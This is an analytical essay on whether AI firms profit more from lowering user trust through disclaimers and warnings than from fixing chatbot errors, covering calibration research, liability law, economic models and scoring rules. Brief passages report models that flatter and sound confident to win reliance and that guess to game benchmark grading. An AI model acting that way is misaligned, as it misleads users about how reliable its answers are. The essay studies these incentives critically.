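# Incentives for AI firms to lower user trust instead of improving reliability

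## Trust, reliability and the gap between them

When people expect more of an AI product than it delivers, its maker can close the gap by improving the product or by lowering people's expectations. Suppose a chatbot gets 4 of every 100 questions wrong, but its users act as if it were wrong on only 1. The maker can reduce the errors to 1 in 100, or it can convince users that 4 in 100 answers are wrong. Someone who measured only the gap could not tell which the maker had done.

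The users could tell the difference. If the firm repairs the chatbot, they carry on as before, and their trust is now justified. If the firm lowers their trust instead, the same 4 answers are still wrong, and users have to find out which ones. The overall error rate doesn't identify them, so a user who wants to catch every error has to check all 100 answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found such a gap in practice. Participants saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Their estimates tended to be too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The size of the gap can't be assumed to hold for current products, because the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old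 and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence.

### Trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system's output is correct, or safe, when people use it for a given task. A chatbot can be reliable enough for a pub quiz but not for drug doses. Trust is a user's belief that the system will be right. Reliance is acting on the output.

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later research builds on, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and someone who doubts a machine may still use it because they have even less confidence in their own ability. A warning notice may therefore lower users' trust without preventing harm, since the harm comes from reliance.

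Overreliance is acting on wrong output, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting correct output. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The table shows 1,000 answers from the chatbot above in four situations.

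| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Wrong answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 wrong answers, users accept everything | 960 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired to 10 wrong answers, users accept everything | 990 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 wrong answers, users reject one in ten at random | 864 | 36 | 96 | 4 |
| 40 wrong answers, users check all 1,000 and catch every error | 960 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

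The third row shows the effect of lower trust when users have no idea which answers are wrong: they reject 96 good answers to avoid 4 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 24 times as much damage as losing a right one, and in that case the user would do better to stop using the chatbot. The results in the last row look excellent, but they require 1,000 checks and assume that every check works.

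A user can accept a wrong answer without being careless. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, quotes the example of a person who is right 60% of the time working with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for that person to follow the system, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Counting each accepted wrong answer as overreliance therefore cannot show who was at fault.

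### Why calibration does not say which side should move

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's reliability. It differs from confidence calibration, which is the match between the probability a model gives for its answers and how often they are right. Lee and See drew trust calibration as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the line (overtrust) and falls short of it below the line (distrust). The users in the example are above the line, and the gap closes if their trust falls from 99 to 96 or if the chatbot's reliability rises from 96 to 99.

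Lee and See could reasonably leave this open because they were writing about pilots, ship crews and plant operators. They argued that no machine is completely reliable, so its design has to convey what it can and cannot do. They told designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and allowed that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes serve better than a more capable one that its operators cannot understand. Calibrated trust is the right target for an operator working with a finished machine, since trust is the only thing the operator can adjust. A firm that sells a chatbot controls both trust and reliability. Calibrated trust is too weak a target for the firm, because a poor product with an honest notice about its limits meets it as fully as a good product does.

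Later research has mostly kept the system fixed and tried to change users' trust in it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) covers 96 papers that tried to calibrate trust. In these studies, the experimenters stated or set the machine's ability and tried to bring trust into line with it. This is a sensible experimental design, but it makes improved calibration a finding about users, so a firm that cites such a finding has not shown that its product got better.

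Calibration also requires someone who can tell whether an output was correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. Whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree has little to do with whether the decision was good. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to its use elsewhere. Error rates make sense for case citations, refund rules and drug doses, but much less for advice on whether to change careers.

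Some ways of lowering trust help users tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe trust that attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole. Suppose that 5 of the chatbot's 100 answers are legal citations, and that 3 of its 4 errors are among them. A targeted warning identifies the outputs or topics likely to be wrong, so a user warned about legal citations can check 5 answers and catch 3 errors. A general warning is the same for every output, and a user who takes it seriously has to check all 100 answers to catch 4 errors. Steyvers and colleagues got a comparable benefit by changing the wording of explanations. When explanations sounded only as sure as the model's internal probabilities justified, people's confidence became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the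 answers had not changed.

### Ways of talking a product down

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer. They distinguish system-side from user-side responses to error. A system-side response reduces the number of wrong answers before anyone sees them, for example by basing the model's answers on verified documents. A user-side response leaves the answer unchanged and tries to change what the user does with it, which firms can do in at least five ways.

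A disclaimer in the terms of service is the least visible kind of warning. It can state that output may be wrong, that users must verify it, and that the firm is not responsible if they do not. It may change what users can claim in court without changing what they believe, since those who never open the terms will not learn of it.

The on-screen notice is easier to see. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the familiar example, and it is a general warning.

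A firm can also train its model to hedge, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedges would warn users about specific errors if they appeared in incorrect answers, but at present they mostly do not. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters scored 5,620 responses that language models gave without being asked to express doubt, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

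A firm can lower users' expectations from the start by renaming its product, replacing a word that suggests it works alone with one that suggests it assists.

A "human in the loop" is a person who checks what an AI system produces. If the firm employs a reviewer who catches errors before the customer sees the output, what reaches the customer is more reliable. If the customer has to do the checking, the firm has shifted the work without improving the product. Passi and colleagues point out that policy already relies on human oversight as a safeguard, while overreliance makes people worse at spotting the mistakes they are there to catch. People also accept the responsibility more often than they do the checking. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), a security vendor's own poll, about 90% of respondents said the responsibility was fully or mostly theirs, but about 30% said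 they regularly check chatbot answers. F-Secure attributes the difference to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong and other evidence is available.

### The trust users have and the trust the law allows them

So far "trust" has meant what users actually believe. The law works with something else, which can be called entitled trust: the trust that a user may place in a product, whether or not the user does. The word comes from the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". The test is objective. It turns on what the public at large may expect, and one buyer's unusual optimism or caution does not matter. The way a firm presents its product counts towards the answer, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.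 (The directive covers software, AI systems included, and leaves out "information", so its application to a chatbot whose only fault is a false sentence is open to argument.)

A firm benefits when actual trust is high and entitled trust is low. Actual trust brings in revenue, because people pay for tools they believe in and use them more. Entitled trust sets what the firm may owe when something goes wrong. Where the law permits it, the firm is best off when a customer believes that 99 answers in 100 are right but the contract does not entitle the customer to believe this. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organisation posting a disclaimer is usually also the one marketing the system, and that the marketing can suppress the scepticism the disclaimer is supposed to raise.

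This complicates the choice between repairing a product and lowering users' trust in it. Being honest about a product's limits reduces sales, so a firm has some reason to avoid it. Fine print that lowers entitled trust but leaves actual trust unchanged costs very little, and it does not close the gap for users. However, Passi and colleagues warn that users who start with a mistaken picture of what a system can do may lose trust over time and abandon it. That should worry a firm whose customers can see its errors, but less so if the errors stay hidden or surface long after the sale.

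### The legal vocabulary

Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives the example of a company that sells doctors an AI system for finding abnormalities in MRI scans. The system works well on sharp images but is unreliable on coarse ones, and the company does not tell buyers this. The system misreads a coarse scan, and a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis.

The patient might sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. The argument is then about the company's conduct, including what it knew, what it tested and whether it followed industry standards. Under strict liability, the company can owe damages even if it took all due care, but in product cases the patient still has to show that the product was defective.

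A product can be defective because its maker left something out of the instructions. This is called failure to warn, and the silence about image quality is a clear case. A product can also be defective in its design. According to an NYU Law course outline, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, finds a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. For the scanner, the alternative might be software that refuses to read images below a certain resolution. Engineers call it abstention when a system declines to answer because it is likely to be wrong. A review on Jotwell explains that the Third Restatement keeps strict liability only for manufacturing defects, where the factory made a particular item incorrectly. It holds designs and warnings to a lower "reasonably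 safe" standard that is closer to negligence.

A warning such as "Do not use below this resolution" helps a doctor avoid a misdiagnosis, whereas a disclaimer such as "The company accepts no liability for misdiagnosis" only determines who pays afterwards, if a court upholds it.

Legal rules differ on whether an adequate warning frees a firm from responsibility. Under a warning-discharges rule, responsibility for the harm warned of passes to the user once the firm has warned adequately. Under non-waivable liability, no warning or contract term can remove the firm's responsibility. American law has leaned both ways. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether a warning can cure a dangerous design, contrasts two official comments. The comment in the older Restatement allowed a warning to make up for a design flaw. The comment in the newer Restatement requires the safer design wherever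 a firm can reasonably adopt it, and normally accepts an adequate warning where no such design is available.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model can show whether a firm profits more from lowering user trust or from improving reliability, given assumptions about costs, liability and what buyers know, but it can't show that those assumptions hold for chatbots. Calibration scores measure whether an AI model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but not whether anyone acts on that confidence.

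Experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of a warning, because they randomly assign who sees it, but they are rarely run in real-world settings. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies in their 96 papers, and in 2026 Blanchard and colleagues still found field studies of organisations' chatbots to be rare. A notice that works on a paid volunteer for an hour may no longer be noticed by a customer in their third month of using a product.

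Terms of service, advertisements and product changes show what firms did, but outsiders usually have to infer why. Court decisions show how a judge applied the law to one set of facts, and they leave out disputes that firms settle privately. Statutes set duties, but their effect depends on who can enforce them and at what cost. Field studies of other industries come closest to a direct answer because researchers can measure whether products improved after a rule changed, though they mostly concern failures that are easier to count than a chatbot's false answers.

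## Economic models of when a firm warns instead of repairing

A firm has a financial reason to repair its product when the repair earns or saves more than it costs. An invented example shows how much this depends on the law. The chatbot from the previous section gets 4% of its answers wrong, and users rely on 90% of its answers. Each answer they rely on earns the firm $2 if it is correct and does $50 of harm if it is wrong. The firm can cut the error rate to 1% for $0.60 per use, or post a warning for $0.01 per use. A weak warning lowers reliance to 80%, and a strong one lowers it to 30%. Neither warning helps users tell wrong answers from right ones.

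Under non-waivable strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm. Under the warning-discharges rule in this example, courts accept either warning, and users then bear the harm. The amounts are in dollars per use.

| What the firm does | Answers relied on | Revenue | Expected harm | Profit under strict liability | Profit under warning-discharges rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 1.73 | 1.80 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
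| Weak warning | 80% | 1.54 | 1.60 | −0.07 | 1.53 |
| Strong warning | 30% | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.57 |
| Repair | 90% | 1.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Repair and weak warning | 80% | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Under strict liability, the firm takes in $1.92 on average from each unrepaired answer that a user relies on and pays $2.00 in damages. The strong warning reduces the firm's losses only by driving away unprofitable business. After the repair, the firm makes $1.48 on each answer that a user relies on, before the cost of the repair, so it chooses to repair.

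Under the warning-discharges rule, the weak warning earns the firm more than twice as much as repair alone. The firm does best with a warning that satisfies the court and changes little. Expected harm falls only from $1.80 to $1.60, and users now bear all of it. The firm could still repair the chatbot after posting the warning, but it would gain only about 5 cents in revenue from the additional correct answers. It would therefore reject any repair that cost more than that, even though the repair in this example would prevent $1.20 of harm.

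The firm's choice depends on which warnings courts accept. If they accepted only the strong warning, the firm would earn $0.57 by warning and $0.73 by repairing, so it would repair. With these numbers, a warning that courts accept earns more than repair alone as long as users keep relying on at least 39% of the answers.

Strict liability can also drive a product off the market. If the price is fixed and the repair costs more than about $1.33 per use, every option in that column loses money. At $2.09 per correct answer, even the unrepaired chatbot would break even, because the price would cover the harm. If users won't pay nine cents more for a chatbot that compensates them in full, they lose little when it leaves the market. The loss is more serious if legal fees or inflated claims push the firm's costs well above the harm it does.

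### Buyers who know the error rate

The example leaves out that users might pay less for a chatbot that harms them. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) begins its survey of the theory with an idealised market in which buyers do pay less for harmful products. Let x be the firm's care, meaning its effort to prevent harm. More care raises the production cost c(x) and lowers the expected harm h(x), both per unit sold.

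With no liability, informed buyers subtract h(x) from what they are willing to pay. The firm loses h(x) + c(x) on each unit, just as if it had paid the damages itself, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, damages replace the discount, but each side also has litigation costs k(x), and the sum becomes h(x) + 2k(x) + c(x). Firms take slightly more care to avoid lawsuits, but the lawsuits use up money without producing anything, and the higher cost reduces sales. In this market no liability does best, and a monopolist takes as much care as a competitive firm.

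If the chatbot's users were this well informed, they would pay $1.60 less per use, and the firm would again lose 7 cents by issuing the weak warning. Repair would again be its only profitable choice, even without a court's involvement.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) use this kind of reasoning to argue that liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products. Firms already lose sales when their products hurt people, and safety regulation often binds them too, so liability may add little. They also estimate that getting one dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. In the chatbot example, the repair saves 75 cents per use, since $1.80 of harm becomes $0.45 of harm plus $0.60 of repair costs. Compensating users for the remaining $0.45 of harm would take at least 45 of those 75 cents in legal expenses. According to Daughety and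 Reinganum, Polinsky and Shavell would have firms pay only for harm to third parties, because customers already make the firm bear their own expected harm by paying less for the product.

In a published reply, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that customers and third parties can be very hard to separate. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a smoker who exposes family members at home. AI tools sold to professionals raise the same problem. When a scanner bought by a hospital misreads an image, the patient is harmed.

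The larger disagreement is about how well markets discipline firms. Polinsky and Shavell concede that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Their idealised market assumes that buyers can observe the firm's care before they buy, and that they know as much as the firm does about how likely and how serious the harm is. It also assumes that the firm learns nothing new between the sale and the harm, and that the cost of care rises in proportion to sales. A chatbot maker tests its model before release and sees complaints afterwards, but its users see neither the test results nor the complaints. If it trains a better model, it pays much of the cost once rather than in proportion to sales.

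Even well-informed buyers may not get enough safety. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020), an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, points out that firms tailor safety to the buyer who is only just willing to buy. If people who value the product more also have more accidents with it, they need more safety than that buyer does. With a chatbot, that buyer might ask for recipes, while the heaviest users ask about their medicines.

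### Buyers who cannot tell, or who misjudge

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can stop entirely when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, so a buyer values it at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market too. The average car on sale is always worth three quarters of its price to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

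The market collapses even though these buyers' trust matches the average quality of the cars on sale. The owners in this model cannot improve their cars, but Akerlof also considers sellers who choose what quality to offer. When buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A firm that cuts its chatbot's errors from 4% to 1% improves the reputation of chatbots in general, and its competitors share the benefit. A general warning can't solve this problem, because firms with reliable and unreliable chatbots can post the same one.

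In Akerlof's model, buyers are right about quality on average. Michael Spence dropped that assumption in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, a competitive market without liability provides the wrong amount of care if buyers overestimate or underestimate safety, and strict liability corrects this.

A short formula shows why. The notation comes from Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, who extended Spence's model. Let s be the probability that the product works and r(s) the probability that buyers believe in. A failure costs the buyer L, and the firm pays back m of it. Making the product costs c(s). In a competitive market the price is c(s) + (1 − s)m, and buyers also expect to bear an uncompensated loss of (1 − r)(L − m). If buyers care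 only about average gains and losses, firms choose the s that makes the total smallest, which gives

c′(s) = m + r′(s)(L − m).

The left side is the cost of one more small improvement, and the right side is the firm's gain from it. Here r′ is how far buyers' beliefs move when real reliability moves by one point. If the firm pays none of the loss (m = 0) and beliefs move as much as reliability does (r′ = 1), the firm spends up to L on an improvement, which is the right amount. If it pays none of the loss and buyers notice only a tenth of each improvement, it behaves as though the harm were a tenth of its real size. If it pays for the whole loss (m = L), beliefs drop out of the formula and the firm spends the right amount whatever buyers think.

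The formula contains the slope of buyers' beliefs, meaning how much they respond to improvements, but not their level. Users who always overestimate a chatbot's accuracy by three points will use it too much, but they still reward every improvement in full. The firm loses its reason to repair when users' beliefs don't respond to improvements. A general warning that lowers everyone's trust by three points changes the level but not the slope, so it gives the firm no new reason to repair.

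When buyers underestimate their losses from a product, the best liability rule depends on the firm's market power. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, find that strict liability is ideal if firms have no market power. A firm with market power already sells too little, and having to pay damages raises its costs and cuts sales further. If its power is large enough, a negligence rule does better, and with still more power it may be best to have no liability.

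Spence assumed that firms could change buyers' beliefs only by changing the product. Scheffman and Appelbaum let firms influence those beliefs directly, through advertising, packaging and labels. In their model, firms can profit from misleading buyers about reliability but never from informing them truthfully. A firm whose customers overrate its product would have to pay to correct them and then cut its price or offer a better warranty. The result holds under both monopoly and competition, but the basic model leaves out reputation and laws against deceptive advertising, which both discourage deception. If Scheffman and Appelbaum are right, a firm needs an outside reward to issue an honest warning. A warning-discharges rule provides one, but it rewards any notice that a court will accept, even if users learn nothing from it.

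### Warranties and silence

Sanford Grossman's 1981 article *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes how good sellers can escape the problem Akerlof described. A promise to pay $50 for every wrong answer a user relied on would cost the maker of the 4% chatbot $1.80 per use and the maker of the 1% chatbot $0.45. The better firm can therefore afford to offer the warranty at a price the worse firm cannot match. Buyers who know this can treat a warranty as evidence of reliability and its absence as a bad sign.

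Plain disclosure can work in the same way if buyers can verify what the firm discloses. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises the argument that rational buyers assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. The best firm therefore discloses its quality, the next best does so to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on. By this logic, buyers should treat a disclaimer as a sign of low quality, just as they treat a warranty as a sign of high quality. If every firm posts a disclaimer, though, buyers can't use it to judge which product is better.

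The argument fails if users assume that a silent firm has a good product. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to work out which of three contestants in an old television game show was telling the truth, then showed them a guess from an AI adviser that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. People who had the worst adviser and were not told its accuracy did worse than they had on their own. Telling people the accuracy prevented this. Disclosure made little difference for the best adviser, because people already expected roughly that accuracy. In a market with users like these, a bad firm would benefit from staying silent, and a good firm would gain very little by disclosing its accuracy. But the participants did not choose between competing advisers, and a side-by-side comparison might have made them more suspicious of silence.

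### When a warning is the better choice

Under a full warranty, users who know the firm will compensate them have no financial reason to check anything. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) analyzes accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help prevent. Strict liability with no exceptions gives the injurer the right incentive to take care but gives the victim none. Shavell found that both sides take proper care if victims who fail to take reasonable precautions cannot recover damages. Both also take proper care under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes due care is not liable and the victim bears any remaining loss. Both results require courts to know how much care each side should have taken. For a chatbot user, courts would need to know which answers a reasonable person would check.

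A warning is the efficient response when the firm cannot repair the product at a reasonable cost and users can avoid the harm cheaply. Suppose an answer carries $2.00 of expected harm if a user acts on it unchecked. Repair costs 60 cents and leaves 50 cents of expected harm, for a total of $1.10. If a check catches every error, it costs less than repair when it takes less than $1.10 of the user's time, or three minutes at $22 an hour. A user can check a shop's opening hours in that time, but not a legal argument.

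Targeting a warning makes it much more competitive with repair. In the previous section, a warning about legal citations let users catch 3 of the 4 errors in 100 answers by checking 5. That leaves 50 cents of expected harm per answer, the same as repair, and the warning is cheaper than repair unless each check costs more than $12.

A firm with non-waivable liability can still use a warning like this. If the warning prevents three quarters of the harm, it also removes three quarters of the damages, and the firm will choose it over a more expensive repair. But the firm does not count the time users spend checking, so it may choose a warning that costs it a cent and costs its users several dollars' worth of time.

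Users also differ in how easily a product can hurt them, and the firm often cannot tell them apart. Miceli, Segerson and Wang (2013), in *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm and May Misperceive Risk*, conclude that in that case especially vulnerable users should avoid the product, and that they will do so only if they bear their own losses. This favours warning users and letting them choose, if they judge the risk correctly.

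### Models in which users choose whether to check

In two models from 2026, the user's main decision is whether to check the product. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user and a developer interact over ten rounds. The developer makes either a safe product, at an extra cost, or an unsafe one, at the risk of a penalty. Some users always adopt the product and others never do. Some check every round and stop using the product once they find it unsafe. The remaining users start by checking every round, then either check less often after a run of good results, or stop using the product after a run of bad results and check it only occasionally. People copy whichever strategies earn the most.

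In the simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. If users always trust the developer, an unsafe product earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. If users check the product and leave when it is unsafe, the unsafe product earns 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 per round, so the safe product is more profitable. But once developers make safe products, users do better by not paying for checks, and when enough of them stop checking, the unsafe product becomes more profitable again.

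Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: users abandon unsafe products, keep using them, or all use safe ones. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. Unsafe products remain popular if the penalty is too small and the product still does users more good than harm, as a chatbot that is right 96 times in 100 generally would.

In the simulations with the penalty of 0.1, developers' behaviour also depended on the cost of a check. Developers became safe when the cost was low and alternated between safe and unsafe behaviour when it was 0.5. At a cost of 1, most developers became unsafe and users stopped using the product. The model contains no warnings, but a targeted warning would lower the cost of checking and so push developers towards safety, whereas a warning that ends the firm's responsibility would reduce the penalty and push them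 towards unsafe behaviour. Bashir and colleagues treat all users as alike and assume that every check reveals the truth. Real users miss errors even when they look for them, so checking would discipline actual developers less than these results suggest.

Hila examines why users who should check a system's answers might not. The paper describes five strategies, from working through the reasoning behind every answer to accepting answers by default, and has users switch between them according to how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila treats the choice across society as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by delegating without checking, whatever others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all checked. People who skip the checks produce more, which puts pressure on careful users to stop checking. Hila calls the result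 delegation lock-in.

Hila concludes that firms can increase usage by making answers sound trustworthy, through fluency, confidence and flattery, rather than by giving users evidence they can verify. Institutional rules, such as audits or a duty to show where a claim came from, could change the payoffs. Hila assumes these payoffs and does not measure them, so the paper explains how lock-in could arise without showing that it has. This account fits with the other model, in which the user who checks bears the full burden of checking while everyone benefits from the pressure on developers, so people check less than would be good for them as a group.

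### A laboratory market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in a market like Akerlof's. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct decision earned about ten cents.

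Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the lemons, about 15%. Depending on the group, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers did not tell participants how many, and they replaced all ten systems after every round so that nobody could stick with a good one. Three groups of 50 saw only the systems' names. Another three groups of 50 also saw each system's accuracy score, but a third of the lemons had high scores too. The last group, of 30 people, faced nine lemons in ten and saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the training data, which together identified the good system with certainty.

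Without the full information, people adjusted too little to the share of lemons in the market. They delegated about 60% of decisions when 3 in 10 systems were lemons and about a third when 9 in 10 were, although in the second case they would have done better to decide almost everything themselves. Their estimates of the share of lemons hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

Showing people accuracy scores led them to choose lemons less often in all three markets, but did not change how often they delegated. Where lemons were rare, they earned 36 more coins per ten decisions. Each correct decision earned 30 coins, so they got roughly one more decision in ten right. The gain was 24 coins when 6 in 10 systems were lemons. When 9 in 10 were lemons, it was 8 coins, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In that market, three of the four systems with high scores were lemons, and a person who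 picked among those four at random would have been right only about a third of the time.

This result supports targeted information more than general warnings, since the scores helped by showing people which systems to avoid. It is weaker evidence about repair, because Erlei and colleagues fixed the quality and behaviour of the sellers, so no firm could respond to disclosure by improving its product. If firms had been able to respond, the cheapest way to win customers might have been to raise their scores without improving their products, as the high-scoring lemons had in effect done.

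The fully informed group could see which system was 90% accurate but delegated only 57.7% of decisions. Compared with delegating everything, this cost them an average of 147 coins each, a little under a fifth of what they could have expected to earn. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations. Across the experiment, people's stated willingness to take risks did not predict how often they delegated. The setting may also have contributed, since nine of the ten systems on the screen were visibly bad. No group saw full information in a market of mostly good systems for comparison.

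If users of real products hold back in the same way, repair is less profitable than in the example at the start of this section. There, users rely on 90% of the repaired chatbot's answers. If they relied on 58%, the firm's profit under strict liability would drop from 73 cents per use to about 26 cents.

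## What calibration scores reward

Buyers who can't spot a chatbot's errors may rely on its test scores, as participants in the laboratory market did when they saw accuracy ratings. This gives firms a reason to raise those scores. A firm can raise some of them just by making its model sound less sure, but others only by making the model more reliable.

Confidence calibration concerns the probabilities a model states, not what its users believe. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence and on 95% of those it gives with 95% confidence.

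### The Brier score

AI researchers now grade language models with a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability the model stated for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. At 95% stated confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025.

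The score favours honest statements. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p.

Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, later split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error and resolution are calculated by grouping answers that have the same stated confidence. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between the share right in a group and the share right overall, averaged the same way, so it is high when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is the share of all answers that are right multiplied by the share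 that are wrong.

Here are four invented models, each of which answers the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 70 | 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 32.5% on 40 answers (13 right) | 0 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.116 |
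| C | 90 | 90% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 70 | 95% on every answer | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

If D's maker retrains it to state 70% confidence instead of 95%, it becomes model A. Its score improves from 0.2725 to 0.21, but its answers stay the same. Users still get 30 wrong answers and can't tell which ones. Model B also makes 30 errors, but 27 of them are among the 40 answers with low stated confidence, so a user who checks those 40 can catch nearly all the errors. Model C makes only 10 errors, so its users get fewer wrong answers without checking anything.

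A, B and C all have zero calibration error, so all three would satisfy a rule that required only calibrated confidence. Of the three, A would be the easiest for D's maker to reach, because it requires neither better answers nor the ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

The full Brier score puts the four models in a sensible order, but anyone who rewards a firm for its score also has to look at accuracy. In weather forecasting, the score's uncertainty term depends on how often it rains, which forecasters can't change. When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the term depends on how many it gets right, and it is as small for a model that is nearly always wrong as for one that is nearly always right. A model that got 10 of the 100 questions right and always stated 10% would score 0.09, the same as C. A model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% would get a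 perfect score of 0.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most AI benchmarks ignore stated confidence. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best strategy under this kind of grading. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

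Some of these errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can hardly learn a date it has seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to teach this, because it lowers the scores people use to compare models.

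Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth graded on a scale of 1 to 10, and its instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about right-or-wrong grading, and adds that training on human ratings can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

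Kalai and colleagues propose that each question come with a confidence target t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.) A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

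p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. That is a gain of 0.6 points when p is 90% and a loss of 0.6 when p is 60%. At exactly 75%, the model does equally well by answering or declining.

The next table applies this to the four invented models. Each one answers only when its stated confidence is above the target.

| Model | Right-or-wrong grading | 50% target (an error costs 1) | 75% target (an error costs 3) |
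| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 70 right, always states 70% | 70 | 40 | 0 |
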